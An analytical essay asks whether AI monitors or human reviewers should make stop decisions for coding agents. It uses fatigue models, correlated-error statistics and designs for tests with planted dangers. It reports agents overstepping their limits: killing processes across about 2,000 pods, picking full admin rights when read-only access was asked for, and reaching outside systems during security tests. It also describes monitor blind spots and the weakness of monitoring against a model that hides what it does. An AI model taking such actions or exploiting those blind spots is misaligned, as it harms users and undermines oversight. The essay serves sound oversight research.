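The colonoscopy studies make skill loss among developers plausible, but they don't show how large it would be, because the two tasks differ. Searching a video image for polyps is a different skill from working out whether a command exceeds what somebody asked for. The doctors also still performed every examination themselves, while a developer in auto mode may not look at the commands at all. That could make the developer's loss larger, but nobody has measured it. The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, in which analysts mostly followed the agent's preference, doesn't measure it either, because it recorded deference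 at one moment and not a decline in ability.

### The next comparison

Suppose the tired reviewers in the earlier example get even less practice, and they now catch only 5 in 100 dangerous actions, down from 15. The monitor still catches 80. Its lead has grown from 65 to 75, although the monitor has not improved. A company that looked only at the lead might conclude that it was safe to delegate something new, such as changes to production systems.

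To avoid this mistake, the company could report the two catch rates separately and check which one had changed. A growing lead is good news if the monitor has improved, as Anthropic's did after Apollo Research tested it.

No one has published a repeated comparison of this kind, so the last step of the argument remains a prediction. The closest evidence of a trend is the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic put at 93% in March and 97% in August. If Anthropic measured both figures in the same way, the share of prompts users refused fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The fall is a little surprising because the users most tired of prompts had the most reason to switch to auto mode, which should have raised the refusal rate among those who remained.

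Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make an agent's work harder to review, even if people's skills stayed the same. Developers often train AI models on human feedback. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward the agent for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The paper presents this as a potential problem, and a company could prevent it by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the actions were right.

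### Erosion or better supervision?

Experienced Claude Code users seem to supervise more actively than new users, which is the main evidence against the whole argument. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic figures from early 2026. Full auto-approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions, but interruptions also rise, from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

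Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. People who approve every action have little need to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they step in when something goes wrong. This is a good argument against the simplest version of the erosion claim, that people stop paying attention, because interruptions should then have become rarer as automatic approval became more common.

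However, many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but the figures don't show how many.

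The rise in automatic approval is ambiguous too. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of Anthropic's study, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have switched to automatic approval because they had preferred it from the start. The users in this part of the study had also signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with 750 sessions by February had therefore averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may never have been typical.

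Data from Anthropic's programming interface, which companies use to build their own agents, suggest the opposite. The Decoder reports that people had some form of oversight over 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If supervisors were saving their attention for the hardest work, the share would be higher on complex tasks. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, though, and they involve so many steps that supervisors have to let most of them pass.

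Experienced users may well have become better at steering the work and worse at preventing individual harmful actions. Someone who watches the agent's general direction can stop it from spending an hour on the wrong design. But their veto over an action that takes a second, such as deleting a branch, is little more than formal, because they will probably be too late to use it.

The agent's own questions used to be part of this supervision. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and 11% of its pauses were requests for approval or confirmation. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode now nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. A question about whether "old branches" included the ones on the server would have saved the branches.

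The users in Anthropic's study also learned to supervise the agent in a product that made them approve actions before it took them. By the time they let it run freely, many had seen hundreds of its commands and had some idea of where it went wrong. A developer who installs Claude Code today starts where those users ended up, in auto mode, but without that experience.

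## The case for letting the monitor decide

Handing stop decisions to a monitor can be the right choice even if it weakens the human veto, because a veto that people rarely use well doesn't protect much. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them, while the human testers refused 13.6%, and only the testers did worse in longer sessions.

Machines can also check far more than people have time to read. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had gained access to real outside systems during misconfigured security tests. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At one minute each, a person working full time would have needed about 77 years to read them. That search came after the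 event, but decisions that have to be made beforehand are multiplying too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

Anthropic also describes actions that auto mode blocked in its own staff's work. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units that run programs on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In another, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control, which a tired developer could easily have approved. Anthropic chose these examples, so they show that the classifier can catch serious mistakes but not how often it does.

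Letting a monitor settle routine requests should also leave people more attention for the serious ones.

### What happened in flagged sessions

Anthropic's best evidence from ordinary use is its comparison of flagged sessions. The developers in those sessions were doing their own work, so unlike the paid testers, they had a reason to care what the agent did.

Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored how explicitly the user had asked for each action and how harmful it was, from 0 (fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). A harm score of 7 or more counted as serious, but auto mode had a lower rate at every severity level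 that Anthropic tested.

Besides the possibility that the manual sessions involved riskier work, there is a problem with the percentages themselves, which are shares of the flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that serious harm is equally common in both modes:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
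| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode is no safer in this example. Its percentage is lower only because the safety systems flagged more of its sessions, perhaps because they ran longer and contained more unusual activity. A bias in the opposite direction is equally possible and would hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

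Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March happened because the classifier treated a vague request as permission. The grader, which is also a model, had to judge much the same thing, whether the user had asked for the action, and could make the same mistake. It would then record some of auto mode's worst errors as actions the user requested, and they would be missing from the 2.4%. Manual sessions would probably lose fewer cases this way, because no classifier had already removed the more obvious kinds of harm from them. People could check for this by grading a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each came from, but Anthropic doesn't report doing so.

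Only fairly large biases could cancel a gap this wide, so the comparison counts in auto mode's favour, but nothing published rules such biases out.

### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, offers a simple model of the argument about attention. A monitor gives each action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and refers the rest to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance that they catch a dangerous action put in front of them, depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

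r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, C is the reviewer's capacity and r_min is the minimum reliability, which Turan sets at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60% after 45 reviews and 20% after 65, where it stays.

Dangerous actions can get through because the monitor allows them without referring them to a reviewer, or because a tired reviewer approves them. Referring more actions reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. Turan simulated this with 125 actions. With a review capacity of 25, the safest policy referred 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Referring every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, so the system with more human review was less safe.

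Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it. As Turan acknowledges, the peak below full referral follows directly from that assumption, and finding the true curve would require a study of real reviewers. The formula also leaves out recovery, so a night's rest does not reduce a reviewer's fatigue. The actions were unusually hard, too. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 as needing either approval or an outright block, whereas in ordinary coding nearly everything a person reviews is harmless. If people do tire in this way, that strengthens the case for sparing them routine requests.

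A more serious problem is that the model assumes the reviewer starts out perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the planted commands even early in a session. If developers also miss most such commands when they are fresh, sparing them routine requests preserves little of value.

Fewer requests could still help by changing what people expect. The players in Wauters's browser game, who knew they were looking for threats, caught about two-thirds of them. A developer who gets three requests a week, each sent because a monitor found something wrong, has a similar reason to read them carefully.

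However, this argument supports a filter that passes serious requests to a human, whereas auto mode and auto-review decide requests themselves. Developers who use these tools save attention, but they mostly use it for other work because they see few serious requests.

### Careful reviewers

Anthropic compared its monitor with hurried reviewers, which is fair if the realistic alternative to the monitor is someone hurriedly clicking "yes". Careful reviewers might have done much better, but hurried ones are what organisations have. Reading 1,000 commands at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, and hardly any employer will pay for that day after day.

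The case for letting the monitor decide is convincing for most of an agent's actions, but much weaker for the few that organisations already review carefully. Before changing a live customer database, for example, a team might test the change on a copy and have a second engineer read every line. Anthropic has not published a comparison of auto mode with that kind of review, so the case may not apply to the actions that could do the most damage.

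### Shared blind spots

A monitor and an agent are often similar models, so they may make the same mistakes. If one checker is wrong 10% of the time, a second is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases. If the second errs only when the first does, both are wrong in 5% of cases, ten times as many, even though their individual error rates are unchanged.

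Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then:

share of cases where both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The obvious remedy is to combine checkers that fail in different ways. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on monitoring what models write as they reason, recommends several layers of monitoring that "hopefully have uncorrelated failure modes". One might expect a monitor from a different model family than the agent to fail in different ways.

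That turns out to help very little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false statements, partly by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method of reading the activity it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest would occur even if the two models failed independently. An organisation choosing a monitor should therefore usually care more about its accuracy than about who made it. (These models judged fixed statements. When one model checks another's work, Gorbett and colleagues note, the errors may be more correlated.)

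One good reply to this objection is that even a second look from the same model has some value. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors come from outside. Its figures are from mid-2025 and probably out of date, but the finding is a reason to separate the monitor from the agent even if both are the same model.

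Some blind spots also have simple fixes. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) gave nine language models a monitoring task in which the sign of trouble was a value of the wrong type for its field. They averaged only 60.9% accuracy, although a 20-line program could do the task perfectly. Once the instructions told them what to compare, they were right at least 99.7% of the time. The study found no sign that more capable models did better without the hint, though nine models are too few to rule out a modest advantage. An organisation can fix a blind spot like this in an afternoon, but only if it knows the blind spot exists.

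People don't automatically catch what the monitor misses, because they often have the same information. In tests by Wu and colleagues, automated approvers missed harm hidden in the code that a command would run. A developer who reads only the prompt can't see that harm either.

A second check therefore needs different information more than it needs a different kind of judge. Zanolini (2026) argues in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that three AI monitors that approve payments by reading the same document are in effect one monitor. The track worker who telephones the railway supervisor may be no better than the signals at judging whether a line is safe, but the call is useful because a person standing next to the bridge has information the signals lack.

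Anthropic's first automated search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them. Nothing in the first search's results would have revealed the gap. A later automated search of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents and no new ones of similar severity.

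### Who decides what is too risky

Some stop decisions also have no single right answer, because they depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly allowing a destructive command is 50 times as bad as wrongly stopping a harmless one, any command with more than about a 2% chance of being destructive is worth stopping. If it is only five times as bad, the threshold rises to about 17%. Two people who agree that a command has a 10% chance of being destructive can therefore disagree about whether to stop it without either being wrong. Turan uses the ratio of 50 for the most dangerous actions and calls it a chosen value. Under the penalties set in the paper, the policy with the lowest penalty was to refer almost everything to a person.

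A monitor's instructions affect where it draws this line. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The result shows that a sentence or two about attitude can change the verdict on at least a third of a set of difficult actions. It doesn't measure how much real reviewers disagree, because Turan designed the roles to differ.

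Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. Approving them on those grounds meant judging whether small damage to someone else's files is acceptable, which is not a technical question.

Supporters of delegation can reply that people should settle such questions in advance, by writing rules, and leave the monitor to apply them. A written rule doesn't change because a developer has a deadline. Anthropic lets organisations add rules for actions that auto mode must never allow, even when one of their own users asks for them. A permission prompt also does little to protect the people with most at stake. When a developer decides whether to delete old branches, the colleagues who own them have no say, and a company rule might protect them better.

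However, administrators can't expect the rules to cover everything. Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes on vague requests, where the right decision depended on what the user had meant, and no administrator can write that down beforehand.

### False assurance and blame

Organisations that delegate stop decisions often keep a person nominally in charge. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 40 such oversight policies and found that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. As a result, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green and Kak (2021), in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, point out the irony that people end up supervising algorithms that were supposed to make up for human deficiencies.

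The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who had little control over a technology but takes the blame for its accident, which protects the technology's reputation. If auto mode let the agent delete the branches, the developer could be blamed in this way, because they had the right to interrupt and the documentation had warned them to review sensitive operations.

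The reply is that this is an objection to pretending that people are in control. An organisation can instead state openly that the monitor decides, and take responsibility for the monitor's mistakes. Green's own proposal goes partly in this direction, since it would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any human oversight they propose works before relying on it.

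The main weakness of this reply is that a company has little reason to act on it, because a nominal reviewer is cheap and useful to have when something goes wrong. Green was also writing about governments, where a caseworker has to use whatever software the agency installs. A developer who chose auto mode for convenience bears more responsibility than that caseworker, though fewer developers have chosen it now that it is the default.

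### An outside view of Anthropic's monitoring

So far the case has mostly concerned honest mistakes by agents. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers a worse possibility, that a model with aims its developers didn't intend causes a catastrophe. It concludes that the risk is low, relying partly on monitoring and on blocking harmful actions. But it is less confident in these measures when the problem is harder to see. It rates catastrophic harm from misalignment it already knows about as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive as only "somewhat likely" to be.

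In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

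The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto or redact it, though Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

This is consistent with the results for auto mode, because a classifier can be very good at stopping a careless deletion but poor at stopping a model that hides what it is doing. OpenAI likewise does not count auto-review as a protection against scheming. But if the risk is low mainly because the models aren't yet capable enough, more capable models will need better monitoring, or better evidence that the monitoring works. An organisation that delegates stop decisions based on this year's results would have to check the monitor again with each new model.

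### Stopping harm and holding authority

Tests can show whether the monitor or a person stops more harm. But even if the monitor is more accurate, letting it decide can take the final say away from people, and a good test result doesn't restore that authority.

Suppose the developer tells the agent to delete all old branches, including those on the shared server. The classifier correctly allows the command because the developer clearly asked for it. A moment later, a colleague calls to say she is about to show one of those branches to a client. The developer now has a good reason to stop the command, but can do so only if it hasn't run yet. No accuracy test would count this as a miss by the monitor, since the developer had authorised the deletion.

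If a company gave every stop decision back to average reviewers, they would have the final say, but they would let dangerous commands through more often. Someone who loses a month of work because a colleague approved one of those commands would get little comfort from knowing that a human made the decision.

A company can let the monitor block whatever it classifies as dangerous and also require a person to approve certain kinds of action before they run, such as any change to the shared server. If either can stop an action and neither can overrule the other's refusal, the person can only add to what the monitor catches. Requiring approval causes some delay and some needless refusals, so the list of actions that need it has to be short. People also have to write the list themselves, because if the monitor selects which actions need approval, the person can again veto only the actions it selects.

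Authority also matters because a miss rate is an average. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 dangerous actions in 100. The first one's misses have nothing in common, while the second misses every deletion hidden in a build script and nothing else. The two would score the same on a test that measured only the miss rate, but the second monitor will keep allowing these deletions until someone with another source of information notices and has the power to stop them.

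## How to test whether people judge independently of the monitor

An organisation can learn how much its people add to its monitor by measuring how often they stop dangerous actions the monitor has allowed. Hardly anyone has done this. As of November 2026, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, knew of no published test of the human reviewers who work behind AI monitors. Apollo Research, Pistillo and Mengesha's employer, had by then attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors to see what got through. Anthropic had not extensively evaluated its human review, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

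### What a person adds to a monitor

Let *m* be the monitor's miss rate and *r* the reach of the person behind it. Let *q* be the chance that this person stops a dangerous action, given that the monitor has allowed it and the person has seen it. The monitor lets through a share *m* of all dangerous actions. The person sees a share *r* of those and stops a share *q* of the ones they see, so:

joint miss rate = *m* × (1 − *r* × *q*)

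The joint miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that get past both the monitor and the person. If *r* or *q* is zero, it equals *m*, and the person adds nothing. With a monitor that misses 20% of dangerous actions, four reviewers would compare like this:

| Reviewer | *r* | *q* | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway supervisor who sees only the stopped trains | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Perfect judge who reads one allowed action in nine | 11% | 100% | 17.8% |
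| Tired developer who sees every action | 100% | 5% | 19% |
| Alert developer who sees every action | 100% | 80% | 4% |

Improving *r* or *q* does little while the other is close to zero. For example, training would not help the railway supervisor, and showing the tired developer more would not help because the developer already sees everything.

If people choose which allowed actions to read, *r* in the formula has to be their reach over the dangerous ones, which may differ from their reach overall. The formula also assumes that people can't release an action the monitor has blocked. If they can, every dangerous action they release adds to the joint miss rate.

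A person and a monitor are statistically independent if the person catches the same share of the dangers the monitor misses as of those it catches. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that this independence is a property of a pair of checkers, so an organisation has to measure it and can't infer it from who reports to whom. Ghanem mainly discusses AI models that write code and AI models that check it, but the argument applies equally to a person and a monitor.

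The test should measure *q*, the share of the monitor's misses that the person catches, because an independent veto doesn't require statistical independence from the monitor. Someone who catches 90% of the dangers the monitor blocks and 60% of those it allows tends to miss the same dangers as the monitor, but still catches most of the ones it misses. Someone who catches 2% of both is statistically independent of the monitor but nearly useless.

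### Refusing the right actions

A person can raise *q* just by refusing more of everything, so a test also has to measure *f*, the share of harmless allowed actions that the person refuses. The test has to show that *q* is clearly higher than *f*.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the ability to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones (sensitivity, written *d′*) from a general readiness to reject (the criterion, written *c*). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. In the notation used here, its formulas are:

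*d′* = z(*q*) − z(*f*)

*c* = −½ [z(*q*) + z(*f*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(2%) is about −2.05. A higher *d′* means the person discriminates better, and a lower *c* means they need less evidence before they refuse.

| Reviewer | *q* | *f* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to refuse | 50% | 2% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
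| Quick to refuse | 80% | 11% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The slow and quick reviewers are equally good at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. An organisation might get either to behave like the other by changing what it rewards, but the guesser would improve only with more skill or better information. A test that counted only the dangerous actions each reviewer caught would give the guesser the same score as the slow reviewer.

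Any test that reports only accuracy can also mislead, because accuracy doesn't show whether reviewers have become worse at spotting errors or more suspicious of everything. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully another AI had checked them. When the evidence carried no labels, the reviewers' accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with a detailed one. They still caught at least 99% of the errors, and their ability to tell correct recommendations from flawed ones (*d′*) stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Accuracy fell because they had become more suspicious and rejected 60% of the correct recommendations, up from 39%. The reviewers were models, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react.

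A person who knows the monitor's verdict has good reason to change their criterion for rejecting an action. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that someone working with a detector should be more willing to reject when it raises an alarm and less willing when it doesn't. In the first worked example of 1,000 actions, 8 of the 107 blocked actions and 2 of the 893 allowed actions were dangerous. The odds of being harmless were about 12 to 1 for a blocked action and 446 to 1 for an allowed one. A sensible reviewer would therefore want evidence 36 times as strong to refuse an allowed action as to refuse a blocked one.

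This can lower *q* a lot. Suppose a reviewer has a *d′* of 2, considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, and has evidence separate from the monitor's. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the reviewer should catch about 98% of the dangers among blocked actions but only 60% of those among allowed ones. Good reasoning would therefore lower *q* somewhat, so a fall isn't necessarily a sign of laziness or blind trust, though the organisation misses those dangers either way. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), the usual measures of accuracy and agreement with the AI don't reveal this kind of shift.

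### Anthropic's testers and classifier, command by command

Anthropic has published enough figures to estimate *q* for its 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one planted dangerous command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
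|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only about 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). Every tester saw the command, so *r* is 1, and adding the testers to the classifier would have cut the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4% (0.110 × (1 − 0.052)). If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, reviewers like these would have to read about 175,000 actions to catch one dangerous action that the classifier missed.

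The estimate of *q* is based on only six catches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%, which puts the joint miss rate between 9.8% and 10.8%. Even at 9.8%, the testers would be a weak second check.

The six catches may not reflect any judgement. If the testers had refused prompts at random, at the 3% rate of ordinary users, they would have caught three or four of the 116 commands on average, and six or more about one time in seven. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the testers' *d′* without their refusal rate for harmless prompts.

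The testers did not see the classifier's verdicts, so deference can't explain why they did worse on the commands it allowed. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, and the most plausible explanation is that some of the commands looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier. The correlation between their errors was only about 0.09, but that is little reassurance because the testers missed 86% of all the commands.

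Developers who use auto mode differ from the testers in ways that affect the formula. They mostly don't watch the actions the classifier allows, so their reach is far below 1. Those who do watch know that the classifier has allowed the action, which probably lowers *q*, but they also care about their own code, which probably raises it.

### Call workers who saw the wrong scores

A software fault provided some of the best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes in real work. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that predicts, from government records, how likely the children are to be removed from their home or reported again. The tool displays a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, it labels the case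 for mandatory investigation, although a worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

The fault made database queries wrongly return zero for some of the tool's inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores afterwards and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores. Their data ran from January 2015, before the tool arrived, to December 2017. They excluded reports on which the worker had no discretion, such as allegations of sexual abuse, leaving 11,802.

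Before the tool arrived, the workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45%, so the tool mainly changed which families they investigated.

They followed wrong scores less often than right ones:

| Cases after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
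| All cases that the tool labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases that the tool labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, corrected score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, all other cases | Around 30% |

The cases with scores that were too low are the closest parallel to a monitor's misses, because the tool had understated the danger. Workers investigated about 60% of them, compared with about 30% of other cases with similar displayed scores. If we count each investigation as a catch, these rates give a *d′* of about 0.8, a modest ability to tell the two groups apart. The workers also seem to have chosen well. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers went on to provide services in more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

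Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share no matter how low the displayed score was, even when the predicted risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they were not clearly less likely to investigate a case whose score overstated the risk.

Besides seeing the score, the workers had heard the call and could open the county's records on the family. Those records held hundreds of items of data and were still correct when the tool's inputs were wrong. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they dealt with low-scoring cases as well as high-scoring ones.

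The tool gave no reasons for its scores and didn't display the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers not to check the original records. The same choice arises with the command to delete old branches. If the prompt contains the agent's own summary of the branches, the developer may rely on it. A list of branches and their owners taken directly from the server would let the developer see whether the summary is wrong.

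The study is limited because the wrong scores came from a fault rather than random assignment. The fault tended to lower a score by erasing a family's real history, and those families may also have sounded more worrying on the telephone. The workers may have given more weight to the call without ever noticing that the score was wrong. That would still protect the children, but it would not show that the workers could detect the machine's errors.

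The corrected scores are also an imperfect standard, because they come from the same model and some used information about the adults involved that had changed since the call. The study did not measure whether children later came to harm. Most importantly, a person with access to the records could easily detect this kind of fault. When a working model makes a mistake because the records themselves are misleading, the worker can check the score only against the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well as these experienced workers.

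Two randomised trials have since tested similar tools. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found that hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 29% when child-protection workers had access to an algorithm. The workers also made better use of information that complemented the algorithm. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County and found that families had fewer later reports of maltreatment when supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records. These results are good reasons to give people such tools, but the trials compared people with a tool to people without one, so they don't show how often people caught the tool's mistakes.

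### How many dangers a test needs

A reviewer who catches 5% of dangerous actions will catch none at all in 60 attempts about one time in 20. An organisation that plants 60 dangers and sees no catches can therefore conclude only that *q* is probably below about 5%. (A quick way to find this limit is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.) Other questions need more cases:

| Aim of the test | Dangerous actions needed |
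|---|---|
| Show that *q* is probably below 5%, if people catch none | 60 |
| Estimate a *q* of around 50% to within 10 percentage points | About 100 |
| Detect a fall in *q* from 50% to 30% between two conditions | About 90 in each |
| Detect a fall in *q* from 15% to 5% between two conditions | About 140 in each |
| Tell a *q* of 5% from an *f* of 3% | About 1,500, plus 1,500 harmless ones |

For the comparisons, these numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. They assume that the cases are independent. One developer's reviews of sixty dangers provide little evidence about their colleagues, so an organisation that wants a figure for the whole team has to spread the cases across it.

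If a reviewer catches none or all of the planted dangers, *d′* can't be calculated, because z of 0% or 100% is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction of adding half a catch and one attempt. Zero catches in 60 attempts then becomes 0.5 in 61, or 0.8%.

### Planting dangers that the monitor misses

The most direct test of *q* is to plant dangerous actions that the monitor is likely to allow and see whether people stop them. The organisation can collect actions the monitor has wrongly allowed in past incidents and attack exercises, vary the details, and check that the monitor still allows the new versions. It then mixes these into a reviewer's ordinary cases, shows the reviewer everything they would normally see, and makes sure approved test actions are not carried out.

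Other industries already test people with planted cases whose answers are known. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds (Pistillo et al.). American clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all of a company's AI agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. This would directly measure the joint miss rate, including misses caused by gaps in reach. But if few of the flaws reached people, it would reveal very little about their judgment. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those. These readers would never see a flaw that the monitors missed, so to measure *q*, Anthropic would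 have to show them such flaws directly.

The test also needs harmless cases that look like the dangerous ones, so a reviewer can't do well by refusing everything suspicious. Wu and colleagues built "safe twins" of their dangerous tasks to test automated approvers, and their own system blocked 1.0% of the twins. For the branch deletion, a safe twin might be the same command in a project where every matching branch belongs to the developer who made the request.

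Planted dangers can make people look better at catching dangers than they are. Reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, and a reviewer who meets a danger every hour will expect the next one. One planted danger per 200 prompts is probably still far above the natural rate, yet a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would need 120 working days to see 60 of them. A team of 20 would see 60 between them in six days.

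The dangers planted in a test may also be unlike the ones the monitor misses. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. A company that tests its reviewers has the same problem, because a destructive command is easier to plant than a missing precaution, such as a backup the agent should have made first. A collection of past misses also contains only the ones somebody found.

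Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test item could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge performance. People would then have a reason to learn to spot test items, or to refuse anything that might be one. Ghanem recommends keeping the test cases confidential, changing them regularly and measuring again whenever the model changes.

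### Judging random samples without the verdict

Reviewers can also judge a random sample of real actions without knowing what the monitor decided. Experts with more time and information then determine which actions were dangerous. Unlike planted cases, a random sample can reveal kinds of danger nobody had thought of, and it provides an estimate of the monitor's miss rate.

Dangerous actions are so rare that the sample has to be large. In the example where the monitor allowed 893 actions and 2 of them were dangerous, a sample would need about 27,000 allowed actions to contain 60 dangerous ones. In the example where only one allowed action in about 9,500 was dangerous, it would need about 570,000. An organisation can reduce these numbers by sampling more heavily from risky types of action, such as deletions and uploads, and then weighting the results. It has to keep some of the sample random,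 because it may be wrong about which types are risky.

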